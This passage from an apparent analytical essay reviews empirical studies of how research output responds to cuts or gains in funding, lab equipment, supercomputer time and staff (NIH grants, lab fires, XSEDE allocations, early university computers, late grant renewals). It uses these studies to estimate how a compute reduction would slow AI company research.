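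The two analyses are more compatible than they look. Results vary so much among grants with the same score that predicting how one grant will do is very hard, but the averages of large groups can still differ. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile by which a score worsens is associated with about 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-percentile difference is then about 96 citations, and the median grant in the sample received about 128. Some of that slope may come from changes over time, since newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. But scores still carry some information about the average value of a large group of grants, which is what an agency needs to know when it cuts thousands of them.

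Li and Agha's result gives a rough estimate of how many citations would be lost by cutting the lowest-scoring grants. If scores follow a normal distribution, the bottom 40% of grants are on average 0.97 standard deviations below the mean, so they should draw about 14.5% fewer citations than the average grant. Cutting them would lose about 34% of all citations, which implies an elasticity of 0.81. This is close to the 0.86 from the stimulus projects, although the two estimates rely on different comparisons.

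The same method applies to a 90% cut, but the estimate is less certain because it assumes that the relationship between scores and citations is as strong among the very best grants as among the rest. Scores for the top 10% of grants average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. These grants should draw 26% more citations than average, so they would retain about 13% of total citations.

| Basis for choosing what to keep | Output left after a 40% cut | Output left after a 90% cut |
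|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight, in the ten-project example | 91% | 40% |
| NIH reviewers' scores, measured by citations | 66% | 13% |
| Random choice | 60% | 10% |

On this evidence, reviewers can tell weaker groups of projects from stronger ones, but they can't reliably identify the dispensable projects in advance. Their choices would avoid only a small part of the loss that random choice would cause. After a 90% cut, research would slow by a factor of about 8 if projects were chosen by NIH scores, compared with 10 for random choice and 2.5 for perfect foresight in the example.

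The 13% may be somewhat too low, since grants in the best two percentiles did better than the rest. But 17% of the grants with the best possible score produced no citations, so a funder that kept only its top-scored grants would still spend part of its remaining budget on work that nobody cited.

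## Losing and gaining equipment

A laboratory whose budget is cut usually loses people, materials and equipment at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost research is due to each. Accidents such as laboratory fires destroy equipment and research material but leave scientists with their jobs, grants and ideas, so any lasting fall in their output comes mostly from the loss of equipment and material.

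*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) uses such accidents to measure how much scientists depend on what is in their laboratories.

### Fires, floods and vandals

Baruffaldi and Gaessler searched news archives and official incident records and found 296 events, including fires, storms, equipment failures and attacks by animal-rights activists. They left out trivial damage, accidents that the scientists' own carelessness may have caused, and events that killed or seriously injured researchers. They emailed about 16,000 scientists at the affected institutions to find out who had lost what, and 1,475 replied. This left 102 events between 1980 and 2012, mostly in North America and Western Europe.

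In more than 80% of cases, newspapers reported the accident within ten days, before anyone could know the long-run consequences. This makes it less likely that they favored accidents that did lasting harm, which would exaggerate the effect.

The 102 accidents damaged the laboratories of 244 lab heads. Baruffaldi and Gaessler matched each of them with a scientist at another institution who worked in the same field and had a similar career length, publication record and type of post. The 488 scientists in the full sample were on average 22 years into their careers and published about four papers a year. The two groups' output followed similar trends before the accidents.

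After the accidents, the affected lab heads published 16% fewer papers than their matches, or about 0.6 fewer a year. When papers are weighted by how often scientists cite their journals, the drop was 18%. Output fell immediately and showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later. The estimates for the last few of those years are less certain, because only the older accidents can be followed for that long.

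The number of papers in the top 5% by citations fell by about 28%, twice the decline among papers in the bottom half.

Lost equipment could explain such a long decline, but lab heads might also have become discouraged, lost staff or acquired a bad reputation. In most sciences, the first author of a paper did most of the work, and the last author heads the laboratory that supplied the money, space and equipment. A discouraged scientist should write fewer first-author papers, but the number of these did not fall, while last-author papers fell by 18%. Middle-author papers fell by 20%, which fits the equipment explanation only if much of what lab heads contributed to those papers was shared equipment or materials.

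The other explanations also fit the evidence poorly. The number of coauthors per paper hardly changed, and other scientists cited the lab heads' earlier papers as often as before. Affected lab heads were more likely to stop publishing altogether or to move to a lower-ranked institution, but the decline looked much the same when Baruffaldi and Gaessler left these people out.

The size of the damage matters up to a point. The percentages below are for publications weighted by journal impact.

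| Damage to the laboratory | Lab heads | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| None, but another laboratory in the department suffered damage | 174 | +8% (could be chance) |
| Less than $100,000 | 71 | −8% (could be chance) |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 84 | −20% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 62 | −26% |
| $10 million or more | 27 | −21% (borderline) |

If the disruption on campus or the choice of comparison scientists had caused the decline, the first row should show a decline among the neighbors too.

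Once damage exceeded $100,000, much greater damage did not reduce output much further. A typical laboratory's equipment and materials are worth between $250,000 and $1 million, so many lab heads in the last two rows had probably lost nearly everything. They still produced about three-quarters of what they otherwise would have, partly because insurers, universities and disaster funds usually paid for at least some replacements. The figures therefore probably understate how much output falls when a laboratory has to manage without its equipment.

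### Equipment that money can't replace

Baruffaldi and Gaessler divide physical capital into generic and specialized capital. Generic capital is what a laboratory can buy, such as microscopes, incubators and the building. Specialized capital is what scientists build up themselves for a particular line of work, such as instruments they designed or animals bred to have a certain disease.

About 40% of the affected laboratories lost only generic capital. Fewer than 10% lost only specialized capital, so Baruffaldi and Gaessler compared laboratories that lost only generic capital with those that lost at least some specialized capital. The first group's output fell steeply for about two years and then returned almost to normal. Its average fall over the whole period was about 6%, which could be due to chance. The second group's output fell by about 24% and did not recover.

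The cost of the damage is a poor guide to what kind of assets a laboratory has lost. In their appendix, Baruffaldi and Gaessler reprint news reports of several fires. A 1993 fire at a medical center in Dallas destroyed $800,000 worth of equipment and work space but little data, and officials expected to lose at least two months. A 1985 fire at a US government marine laboratory destroyed at most $500,000 worth of equipment, but also most of 25 years of data on ocean life and 25,000 vials of fish eggs.

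A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 caused about $4 million of damage. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that "had taken 14 years to develop". Much of the research data survived because the backup computers were in another wing, but living strains are much harder to back up.

The comparison between the two groups is less secure than the overall result. Accidents struck laboratories more or less at random, but whether a laboratory had specialized capital to lose depended on its head's earlier choices. Laboratories that lost such capital also tended to suffer more damage overall. The difference remained when Baruffaldi and Gaessler accounted for the cost of the damage, research field, laboratory size and the head's seniority.

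### Why a loss can be permanent

Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain these results with a model of a scientist's career. The scientist starts with a new laboratory full of generic capital, which becomes less useful as technology advances:

Generic capital after t years = K(0) × e^(−θt)

K(0) is the initial amount and θ is the rate at which it becomes obsolete. At θ = 0.1, generic capital loses half its value about every seven years. The scientist uses it to build specialized capital for a chosen topic, and this takes time:

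Specialized capital added per year = share of time invested × generic capital

The rest of the scientist's time goes into producing results:

Output per year = share of time left × productivity of the topic × (specialized capital)^β

The exponent β is the elasticity of output with respect to specialized capital. The topic's productivity also declines at rate θ, as scientists answer its best questions and better topics appear elsewhere.

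In this model, a scientist does best by first spending all their time building specialized capital, then switching entirely to producing results. For a scientist with a long career ahead, the building phase lasts ln(1 + β)/θ years, or about seven years if β is 1 and θ is 0.1.

Suppose a fire destroys all the specialized capital just as the building phase ends. The scientist needs seven more years to rebuild, and the generic equipment is now worth half as much as at the start. The new stock of specialized capital is therefore half as large as the old one, and yearly output from then on is half what it would have been without the fire. If the fire comes seven years later, the rebuilt stock and the yearly output are only a quarter as large.

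The loss is permanent in this example because the scientist has to rebuild with aging equipment. A limited career has a similar effect, since a scientist who spends seven of their last ten years rebuilding can't recover the loss. The loss would be temporary if the career never ended and generic capital were constantly renewed. An organization comes closer to this than an individual does, because it can keep buying equipment and doesn't retire.

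In the same model, some losses can free a scientist to change direction. At the end of the building phase in the example, moving to a new topic would mean seven more years of building with older equipment. The new topic would have to be more than four times as productive to justify the move, so the scientist stays with an obsolete topic even when another is two or three times better. After the fire, the scientist has no equipment left to give up, so any better topic is worth choosing.

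If the new topic is three times as productive, the scientist eventually produces 50% more per year than without the fire, but output over the rest of the career is still 25% lower because the later gain doesn't make up for seven years of rebuilding. Yearly publications can therefore recover despite a large overall loss.

Older laboratories are more likely to contain obsolete capital, so the model implies that their heads should change research direction more often and recover better. Baruffaldi and Gaessler tested this by splitting the sample at the median laboratory age, about 14 years. Output fell by about 26% in newer laboratories and 12% in older ones. Among laboratories that lost specialized capital, it fell by about 33% in newer ones and 16% in older ones.

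Changes of direction were measured by the share of keywords in a scientist's papers that were absent from that scientist's earlier papers. This share rose by about 5 percentage points among heads of older laboratories but not among heads of newer ones. One affected plant ecologist described starting a new career direction after the age of 59 and finding it "vastly rewarding".

Replacing old generic equipment can raise output. Among lab heads who lost only off-the-shelf equipment, those in the oldest third of laboratories later produced about 63% more impact-weighted publications than the lab heads they were matched with. One affected scientist, who received new equipment for old and a well-equipped laboratory, said the research group "came out of it very well". The oldest third is a small group and the estimate is imprecise, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Heads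 of older laboratories also differ in seniority, contacts and access to money, which could have helped them recover.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

Specialized capital is hard to replace because building it takes years of a skilled person's time, which suggests that losing skilled people should also do lasting damage. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the two losses using events in the history of German science.

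The Nazi government dismissed many university scientists because they were Jewish or politically unacceptable. During the Second World War, Allied bombs then destroyed university buildings and equipment. Neither event was a response to a decline in a department's research quality. Waldinger could therefore estimate how much output a department lost when it lost 10% of its scientists or 10% of its facilities.

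A 10% loss of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction lasted. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and this reduction did not last. If output is normally distributed, these losses would move an average department to about the 42nd and 48th percentiles, respectively. Converting the figures to elasticities would require knowing how large a standard deviation is relative to average output. They do show that losing a given share of scientists reduced output about four times as much at first as losing the same share of physical capital, and far more over time.

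Dismissing star scientists reduced research output much more than other dismissals did, because stars attract other successful scientists to a department. A department that lost a star could not undo the damage just by filling the post. Later studies of scientists who die or leave examine this effect on colleagues more closely.

Waldinger's result on bombing seems to conflict with the 20-year decline that Baruffaldi and Gaessler found. The kind of capital lost explains part of the difference. Most of what bombs destroy in a university is buildings and standard equipment, which a government can replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler also found that the effect was short-lived when laboratories lost only generic capital.

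Another difference is that Waldinger followed departments, while Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals. If a fire permanently reduces a professor's output by a quarter, the department's output can still return to normal when the professor retires 15 years later and a successor builds a new laboratory. According to Baruffaldi and Gaessler's initial analysis, other members of the damaged laboratories also recovered, though junior members took longer than senior ones. These members could more easily take their skills to another laboratory than the head could replace a collection built over a career.

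The two studies are therefore compatible. An organization that can still buy equipment and hire people recovers from lost equipment within years or, at worst, as its staff turn over. Neither study covers an organization that can't buy replacements, because postwar Germany rebuilt its universities and most of the affected lab heads received some help. A lasting shortage of generic equipment could do much more harm than either study estimates.

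### A new X-ray source near Oxford

Studying gains in equipment is another way to measure its value. The Diamond Light Source, a £380 million facility in Oxfordshire, opened to users in January 2007. It is a synchrotron, a ring 561 meters around in which fast-moving electrons give off very bright X-rays. Scientists use these X-rays to study proteins, new materials and other things at scales too small for ordinary microscopes.

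The government built Diamond near Oxford, in an area that was already a scientific center, so simply comparing research there with research elsewhere would be misleading. Helmers and Overman (2017), in *My Precious! The Location and Diffusion of Scientific Research*, instead compare it with research near Daresbury, close to Manchester. Daresbury was the home of Britain's previous synchrotron, and the government planned to build Diamond there until it changed its mind in 2000 after heated debate. Research near Daresbury therefore gives a rough idea of what would have happened near Oxford without Diamond.

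In the 2013 draft of *My Precious!*, Helmers and Overman started with 347 papers from experiments at Diamond. They added related papers, identified by counting shared references, and located the authors by postcode. They then used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes after 2007 in places close to Diamond with changes in places close to Daresbury.

Proximity to Diamond increased the number of articles by scientists within 25 kilometers by about 11% over 2000 to 2010, Helmers and Overman reported in a summary for the London School of Economics. The gain included papers by scientists who had not used the machine, perhaps because they learned from neighbors who had. They attribute most of the gain to an increase in the number of scientists working nearby, mainly people new to the field rather than established scientists who had moved there. They found no sign that individual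 scientists became more productive.

On this evidence, new equipment raises output largely by attracting people to work with it. A lasting loss of equipment might therefore reduce output partly by discouraging people from entering a field, an effect that would take years to show up in publication counts.

The 11% is a local effect, so it doesn't measure Diamond's contribution to British science as a whole. Academics anywhere in the country can apply to use the facility for free, and the comparison leaves out any benefit that reached Daresbury as well as Oxford. Researchers have published almost 12,000 papers on work at Diamond since 2007, according to UKRI's *UK’s national synchrotron facility reports £2.6 billion impact*. That count overstates Diamond's contribution because it includes work that scientists could have done elsewhere. Users told Helmers and Overman that without Diamond they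 would have gone to synchrotrons abroad or had to give up their line of research.

The dispute also produced a case of lost equipment when Britain closed the Daresbury synchrotron in August 2008. In the 2013 draft, Helmers and Overman compared the area around it with a third research center, in Newcastle, and found little evidence that output near Daresbury suffered. The machine was obsolete by then, and its users could apply for time on a better one. The data also end only two years after the closure, so a slow decline might not have appeared yet.

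### What an AI company would keep

Baruffaldi and Gaessler's distinction between generic and specialized capital applies to an AI company's assets. Chips and data centers are generic, because any company with enough money can buy or rent them when they are available. The most important specialized assets are model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Others include researchers' own datasets and the software they build to launch, track and compare experiments.

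| Asset | Kind of capital | After a compute reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Generic | Shrinks |
| Software and data that anyone can buy or download | Generic | Intact |
| Model weights | Specialized | Intact, but running the models takes chips |
| Datasets that the company has collected, cleaned or generated | Specialized | Intact, but generating more takes chips |
| Experiment software and records of past results | Specialized | Intact, though some software may need changes to suit fewer chips |

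A compute reduction therefore resembles the losses that laboratories recovered from, because it leaves the company with its specialized capital, which laboratories could not replace. The company can also copy its weights, data and software to another site, so even a fire in a data center should destroy little of that capital. If the reduction were brief, the company could resume its research quickly once it had chips again.

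While the reduction lasts, however, the loss is likely to be much larger than the 6% that Baruffaldi and Gaessler measured for generic capital. The lab heads they studied could usually replace what they had lost, but a company under a compute limit can't. They also assume in their basic model that a scientist who already has specialized capital can produce results without using generic capital directly. That may be nearly true of a geneticist with a unique strain of fruit flies, but an AI researcher needs chips for every experiment.

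Baruffaldi and Gaessler mention a more general version of their equation that allows for this:

Output per year = share of time left × productivity of the topic × (specialized capital)^β × (generic capital)^γ

The exponent γ is the elasticity of output with respect to generic capital. Tadepalli's equation for AI research gives compute an exponent of 0.45. If γ had that value, a tenfold cut in compute would at first reduce output to 35% of its previous level, even with all the specialized capital intact.

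The loss would then grow. In the model, scientists build specialized capital at a rate proportional to their generic capital, so with a tenth of the chips, the same effort would add new weights and datasets a tenth as fast, while the existing ones became obsolete. Researchers could offset part of this by using their remaining chips more carefully, which the model doesn't include.

Losing both chips and model weights would be far more serious than losing chips alone. If a treaty required companies to delete certain models, or an attacker destroyed every copy of one, repeating a three-month training run with a tenth of the original chips would take two and a half years, unless researchers had found a more efficient method.

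A compute reduction would also affect the direction of research. In the example of the scientist at the end of the building phase, a new topic had to be more than four times as productive as the current one to justify a move. If generic capital then fell to a tenth of its previous level, the new topic would have to be 40 times as productive, because specialized capital for it would take so long to build. Consistent with this, heads of newer laboratories who lost only generic capital were less likely than their matches to change direction. AI companies might likewise keep refining the models they already had. The exception would be research that needs little compute, which the model of the scientist's choice leaves out because it assumes that every topic needs the same equipment.

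## Cutting or adding computing time

An AI company that lost most of its chips would still have its staff, data and model weights. Scientists who get less supercomputer time than their projects need are in a similar position, because they keep their colleagues, grants and data and lose only computation. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied a US system that created hundreds of such shortfalls.

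### How XSEDE shared out its supercomputers

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded XSEDE, a network of supercomputers across the United States that served researchers until 2022. The physicists who first detected gravitational waves, in 2015, used it to analyze their data.

Researchers could apply every quarter for time on the machines, measured in service units, each roughly an hour's work by a single processor core. Applicants described the computations they planned and ran tests to show how much time these would take. A committee of about 60 computational scientists then recommended an amount of time for each project based on its needs. The reviewers judged each application on its own, without knowing how much time other people wanted or how much was available. They accepted about 70% of applications, and most of the others succeeded in a later quarter.

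The recommendations usually added up to more time than the machines could supply. Staff first moved projects from crowded machines to similar ones with room to spare. If that wasn't enough, they reduced the recommendations with a formula, which simplifies to:

Award = (1 − G) × (Rn + F × Ro) × size factor

Rn is the part of the recommendation that corresponds to the project's NSF funding, and Ro is the rest. F gives Ro a lower priority, and the size factor cuts large awards more than small ones. G is the general reduction, which a computer program sets just high enough for the awards to fit the available computing time.

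Suppose the committee recommends 10 million units for a project that gets 60% of its money from the NSF, with F at 0.75 and a size factor of 1. The project gets 8.1 million units in a quiet quarter, when G is 0.1, and 5.4 million in a busy quarter, when G is 0.4. The difference depends only on how much time other researchers need, not on the quality of the project.

Boudou and McKeon therefore compared grants in the same field and starting year, adjusting for the size of the recommendation and the share of NSF funding. Among these grants, the fraction of recommended time a researcher received had no detectable link to seniority, university type, or earlier papers and citations.

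The sample began with 1,063 grants from 2015 to 2022, of which 720 could be linked to at least one paper. Removing nine with data entry errors left 711. The average grant led to 6.4 papers. The committee recommended 41.7 million units on average, and researchers received 35.7 million. At least a quarter of the grants received everything the committee recommended, a tenth received 59% or less, and none received less than about 30%.

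### Does 10% more computing time bring 15% more papers?

Boudou and McKeon report that a 10% larger allocation leads to 15% more papers, which would be an elasticity of about 1.5. That would be surprising, because most measured elasticities for research money are below 1. It would mean that halving a project's computing time cuts its output by 65%. It would also mean that XSEDE should have met some projects' needs in full and turned others away, since each extra unit would produce more papers in a project that already had plenty.

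Their own regression gives a smaller effect. It relates the logarithm of the number of papers to the share of the recommended computing time received, with a coefficient of 0.902. Raising that share by 10 percentage points therefore increases the number of papers by 9.4% (a factor of e^0.0902).

The 15% figure seems to come from treating a compounding effect as if it could be divided evenly. Going from 0% to 100% of the recommended time would multiply papers by e^0.902, or 2.46, an increase of 146%, and a tenth of that is about 15%. The same method reproduces the paper's estimate that going from 59% to 100% of the recommended time brings 60% more papers, but the correct figure is 45%.

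A gain of ten percentage points can also be more than a 10% increase in computing time. A researcher who moves from 85% to 95% of the recommended time gains almost 12% more time. Estimating the elasticity directly avoids this problem, and the direct estimate in an appendix is 0.61, with a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.97. That interval includes the 0.45 that Tadepalli uses for compute in AI research but is far below 1.5.

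The table shows the number of papers as a percentage of what full allocations would have brought.

| Share of recommended time received | Regression on the share | Elasticity of 0.61 | Elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 85% |
| 50% | 64% | 65% | 35% |
| 30% | 53% | 48% | 16% |

The first two equations fit the data about equally well and nearly agree down to a share of 30%, but they diverge below that. At a share of 10%, one predicts 44% as many papers and the other 24%. The regression on the share also implies that researchers with no computing time would publish 41% as many papers, which makes no sense for papers that thank XSEDE for its computers. Predictions from this study about a tenfold cut therefore depend more on the choice of equation than on the data.

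At an elasticity of 0.61, XSEDE was right to spread its shortages across projects. Ten equal projects that each receive half the computing time they need together produce as much as 6.5 fully supplied projects, which is more than XSEDE would get by supplying five in full and rejecting the other five.

The estimate could overstate the loss for two reasons. Boudou and McKeon mostly counted papers that acknowledge XSEDE, so if a researcher ran the missing simulations on other machines, the resulting papers might not be counted. They also combined each grant with its renewals, and the shortage eased in 2021 when several new machines opened. A productive project that kept renewing until then would tend to have both more papers and a larger share of its recommended time.

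The sample leaves out grants that produced no papers, so it can't include projects that a shortage stopped completely. Researchers who received a larger share were not significantly more likely to be in the sample, which suggests this bias is modest for the shortfalls that XSEDE imposed.

### Why lost computing time is hard to replace

An elasticity of 0.61 is still high compared with the results for a single source of money. In Jacob and Lefgren's study, a whole NIH grant raised output by only 7%, probably in part because rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Supercomputer time has fewer substitutes, since a large simulation often can't be split among several small machines. One researcher who simulated how pollution and heat spread told Boudou and McKeon that typical university clusters were too small.

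The loss can be even larger when projects need a minimum amount of computing time. Suppose a project spends the first 30% of its time on setup and calibration and produces results in proportion to the time that remains. A 10% cut then removes 14% of the results, which is close to the headline claim. A 50% cut removes 71%, and a 70% cut removes all of them. If many projects worked like this, the measured elasticity should have been above 1. Most researchers could probably drop their least useful simulations, which lowers the elasticity.

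For much deeper cuts, the elasticity could be higher or lower. It would rise if most projects had too little computing time for the smallest simulation worth running, and fall if researchers had time to redesign their work, for example by using coarser models or choosing questions that need less computation.

The XSEDE data give some indication of how much redesign could help. Among projects that received the same share of the time they needed, those that needed ten times as much produced only about 1.9 times as many papers (an elasticity of 0.28). A researcher who plans a small project therefore gets many more papers per unit of computing time than one who plans a large project and loses part of the time. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between projects with different shortfalls, because large and small projects differ in many ways and a paper from a large simulation may matter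 more.

### Newer topics and fewer citations

Boudou and McKeon also examined what researchers did with the extra time. Their coefficients imply that when the share rises by 10 percentage points, the topics in a grant's papers are on average about 6.5% less common in other researchers' work, and each paper covers about 4% more topics.

Other effects appear only in a grant's most extreme papers. Its most up-to-date paper uses topics that are about five months newer, and its most exploratory paper covers slightly more topics that are new to the researcher. Its least-cited paper receives about 6% fewer citations. Average citations also fall a little, but the change could be due to chance.

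Some of these results could arise because researchers with more computing time write more papers. Even if the researcher's choices are the same, a grant with eight papers will tend to include a stranger paper and a less-cited paper than a grant with four, because more papers give more chances for an extreme one. The effects on average popularity and breadth are safer evidence that the research itself changed.

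A later version of the study is a chapter of McKeon's 2026 dissertation, *Technology commercialization, competition, and the direction of innovation*. McKeon keeps the main conclusions and interprets the lower citation counts as a possible trade-off between opening new directions and having an impact. Boudou (2026) lists the paper as under revision for the journal *Organization Science*.

If the changes are real, a cut in computing time removes unusual work first. This could be because researchers become more cautious, or because they had already ranked their conventional projects highest. Boudou and McKeon can't tell these explanations apart. Babina and colleagues found a similar pattern after cuts in federal money, when basic research fell much more than applied research.

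### The first university computers

XSEDE's users had already built their research around supercomputers, but some fields depend on them much less. According to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), a study at Clemson University found that chemistry departments with access to a top supercomputer were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments were 35% more efficient. Computer science, economics and English showed no gain. Universities that buy supercomputers differ in other ways from those that don't, so it is uncertain how much of these gaps the supercomputers caused.

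The arrival of the first digital computers is a better test of where computing matters. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, used old surveys and university archives to record 2,200 computer installations at 184 American universities between 1951 and 1971. They linked the installations to the universities' publications.

Early computers were so expensive that similar universities got them years apart, often depending on who would pay. New York University installed a UNIVAC I in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago received the same model in May 1958 as a gift from its manufacturer. Researchers could rarely use a machine at another site. Staff at Oregon State University had access to a computer in Los Angeles, but they could transmit data for at most an hour and a half a day,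 and several had to travel there to correct their programs.

To identify which subjects stood to gain from computers, Aldighieri and Malpassi searched papers from 1940 to 1944 for words connected with hand calculation, mechanical calculators and numerical methods. They labeled a subfield as exposed if the share of its papers with such words was above the median for its broad area, such as the physical sciences. Because the measure predates digital computers, a postwar boom in a subject could not affect it. It predicted well which fields would use computers in the early 1960s, except in the life and health sciences.

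The study compared the gap in paper growth between exposed and unexposed subfields at universities that had a computer with the same gap at universities still waiting for one. Suppose papers rise by 40% in exposed subfields and by 20% in the others after a university installs a computer, while both groups grow by 10% at universities without one. The estimated effect is then 20 percentage points. A general increase in a university's budget doesn't affect the estimate unless it favors subjects that used to rely on hand calculation.

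Ten years after a computer was installed, exposed subfields of the physical sciences were publishing about 15% more papers than they would have without it, relative to unexposed subfields, and their papers drew about 22% more citations each. In the social sciences, the gains were 10% in papers and 32% in citations per paper. The life and health sciences showed no clear effect, as expected, because earlier hand calculation did not predict computer use in those fields.

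These figures leave out any benefit that the unexposed subfields also received. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore also estimated the total effect on each subfield by comparing universities before and after installation.

| Gain after a computer arrived (physical and social sciences) | Subfields with little earlier calculation (10th percentile) | Subfields with much earlier calculation (90th percentile) |
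|---|---|---|
| Papers | +17% | +31% |
| Citations per paper | +24% | +51% |

The gap between the columns is more reliable than the gains themselves, because some universities might have acquired computers while expanding their science for other reasons, which would raise both columns. Aldighieri and Malpassi argue that this problem is limited because money for computers often came from special equipment grants and manufacturers' gifts.

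Even the larger gains are small compared with the increase in computing power. The first electronic computers were about 1,000 times faster than the mechanical devices they replaced. If a university's computing power rose a thousandfold and its most exposed subfields published 31% more papers, the elasticity of papers with respect to computing was about 0.04. Total citations (papers multiplied by citations per paper) roughly doubled, which gives an elasticity of 0.1.

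The small gains of the 1950s are consistent with the 0.61 from XSEDE. Before 1951, scientists had organized their research so that it needed little calculation, and even ten years after installation only about a tenth of a university's papers used or mentioned a computer. The measured gain is therefore what computing added to research that was already possible without it. XSEDE's users had chosen problems they could not solve any other way, so taking computing time away from them stopped work directly. Modern AI research is much more like the work done on XSEDE, so the 1950s gains would be a misleading guide to how much a compute reduction would reduce its output.

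### Ideas that waited for computers

Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that computers helped most where a lack of calculation, rather than a lack of ideas, had been holding research back. Weather forecasting is the clearest case. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for predicting the weather by calculation, but nobody could do the arithmetic quickly enough by hand. In 1950, a team led by Jule Charney used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to make the first successful forecast of this kind.

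Chemistry followed a similar course. The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that quantum mechanics supplied the laws underlying chemistry but that the equations were "too complicated to be soluble". Chemists began solving some of them on computers around 1950. In 1958, John Kendrew used a computer at Cambridge to work out the three-dimensional structure of the protein myoglobin, and he shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

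Citations suggest that such cases were fairly common. Papers that used or mentioned computers generally cited newer work than comparable papers, but their oldest reference was about 1.3 years older (the average was 20 years). The oldest references also scored 32% higher on a measure of how long a paper had gone almost unnoticed before attracting attention. These are only correlations, although the comparison adjusts for author, university, year and topic.

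The speed of the gains also fits the explanation. University computers raised output within years, as we would expect if researchers already had problems ready to run. When a technology requires people to reorganize their work, the benefits usually take decades to appear.

But the growth in papers does not necessarily mean that each scientist became more productive. The number of authors also grew faster in the exposed subfields, so computers may have raised output partly by attracting researchers, as the Diamond synchrotron did near Oxford. Some subjects that hired more people would have produced more papers even without a stock of old ideas.

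The effect of a compute cut on AI research depends in the same way on whether ideas or experiments are scarce. If researchers have many promising ideas they haven't had the compute to test, progress depends mostly on how many experiments they can run, so a cut slows progress almost in proportion. If good ideas are scarce, a company can drop many routine experiments and lose little.

### AI researchers with few chips

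One way to find out which of these cases applies is to ask AI researchers what holds them back. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed researchers in the United States in 2022, and 410 completed the questionnaire. About two-thirds worked in universities and most of the others in companies.

Respondents were more concerned about people than about compute. When rating what made their most significant recent project succeed, 90% called specialized knowledge or talent very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They also said they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

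The question about a doubled budget measures marginal returns. It suggests that for most of these researchers in 2022, an extra dollar was worth more spent on staff than on chips. It doesn't show how they would have managed with much less compute. Even with the compute they had, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they didn't have enough. People also tend to choose projects that suit their equipment, so a researcher with few chips may rarely have to reject an idea for lack of them.

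The survey is also old. Gelles and colleagues conducted it before ChatGPT came out, when far fewer researchers worked on large language models. 59% of respondents strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, but only 40% expected it to do so over the next one.

A newer study, *Chasing Compute* by Hao, Huang and colleagues, focuses on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The researchers collected 34,828 papers from eight leading computer science conferences between 2022 and 2024 and identified 6,517 about foundation models. They used an AI model to extract chip details from each paper and surveyed 229 first authors to fill in what the papers left out.

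Papers that used more compute were more likely to be accepted. However, Hao and colleagues conclude that adding chips does not by itself increase research impact. They also found no correlation between compute and whether a paper came from a university or a company.

The correlation between chips and paper acceptance doesn't show what would happen if a laboratory lost its chips. Strong groups attract both chips and good researchers, which would produce the correlation even if compute made no difference. Incomplete reporting also makes compute look less important than it is. Authors rarely report failed experiments, so the chips recorded in a paper can be a small part of what the research used.

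Both studies also mainly cover people who work with far less compute than the leading AI companies. Gelles and colleagues found that the researchers who used the most compute worried most about not having enough to contribute to the field in future. This suggests that they depended on compute more because of the kind of research they did than because of a general lack of resources.

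## Researchers who leave after a cut

Most laboratories spend far more on people than on computing or equipment. When money runs short, the head of a laboratory has to stop paying someone, and that person may have another job by the time the money returns. A funding gap of a few weeks can therefore make a laboratory lose a researcher who took years to train.

The dismissals in Nazi Germany and the emergency grants to Soviet scientists showed how much research output depends on keeping researchers, but both happened in extreme circumstances. Late grant renewals in the United States are a better guide to ordinary budgets.

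### Grants that arrive late

The NIH's standard research grant, the R01, lasts four or five years, and the head of the laboratory can then apply to renew it. Only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year, and even successful applicants can have a gap between grants. Congress often passes the federal budget late, and the NIH then postpones its decisions on all but the highest-priority grants. Applicants who fail the first time also have to wait months to reapply.

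*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines R01 grants that the NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. About a fifth of the renewals came more than 30 days late, with a median delay of 88 days, or less than 5% of a five-year grant. Every laboratory in the study eventually got its money, so the comparison is between prompt and late renewals.

Tham and colleagues used payment records from 33 universities to identify everyone a laboratory had paid from its NIH grants in the year before its old R01 ran out. They linked these people to US tax records, the 2020 census and biomedical papers. Their main results concern about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that had only one R01. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare people in laboratories whose R01 was renewed late with people in laboratories whose R01 was renewed on time in the same year.

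| Group | Change in the chance of not working in the US | Change in earnings of those who kept working in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in laboratories with one R01 | +3.0 percentage points | −20% |
| Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers | +6.1 points | −20% (borderline) |
| Technicians, other staff and undergraduates | +2.6 points (borderline) | −34% |
| Faculty | +0.3 points (could be chance) | −5% (could be chance) |
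| Everyone in laboratories with several R01s | −0.9 points (could be chance) | −6% (borderline) |

Tham and colleagues describe the 3-point effect as an increase of almost 40%, using an unusual baseline. When renewals came on time, the share of people not working in the US rose by about 8 points, from 4.2% just before the old grant expired to 12.3% five years later, because many laboratory jobs are temporary. The 40% is relative to that 8-point rise. Relative to the 12.3%, the increase is about a quarter. Laboratories with late renewals averaged between eight and nine members, so roughly one extra person stopped working in the US for every four such laboratories.

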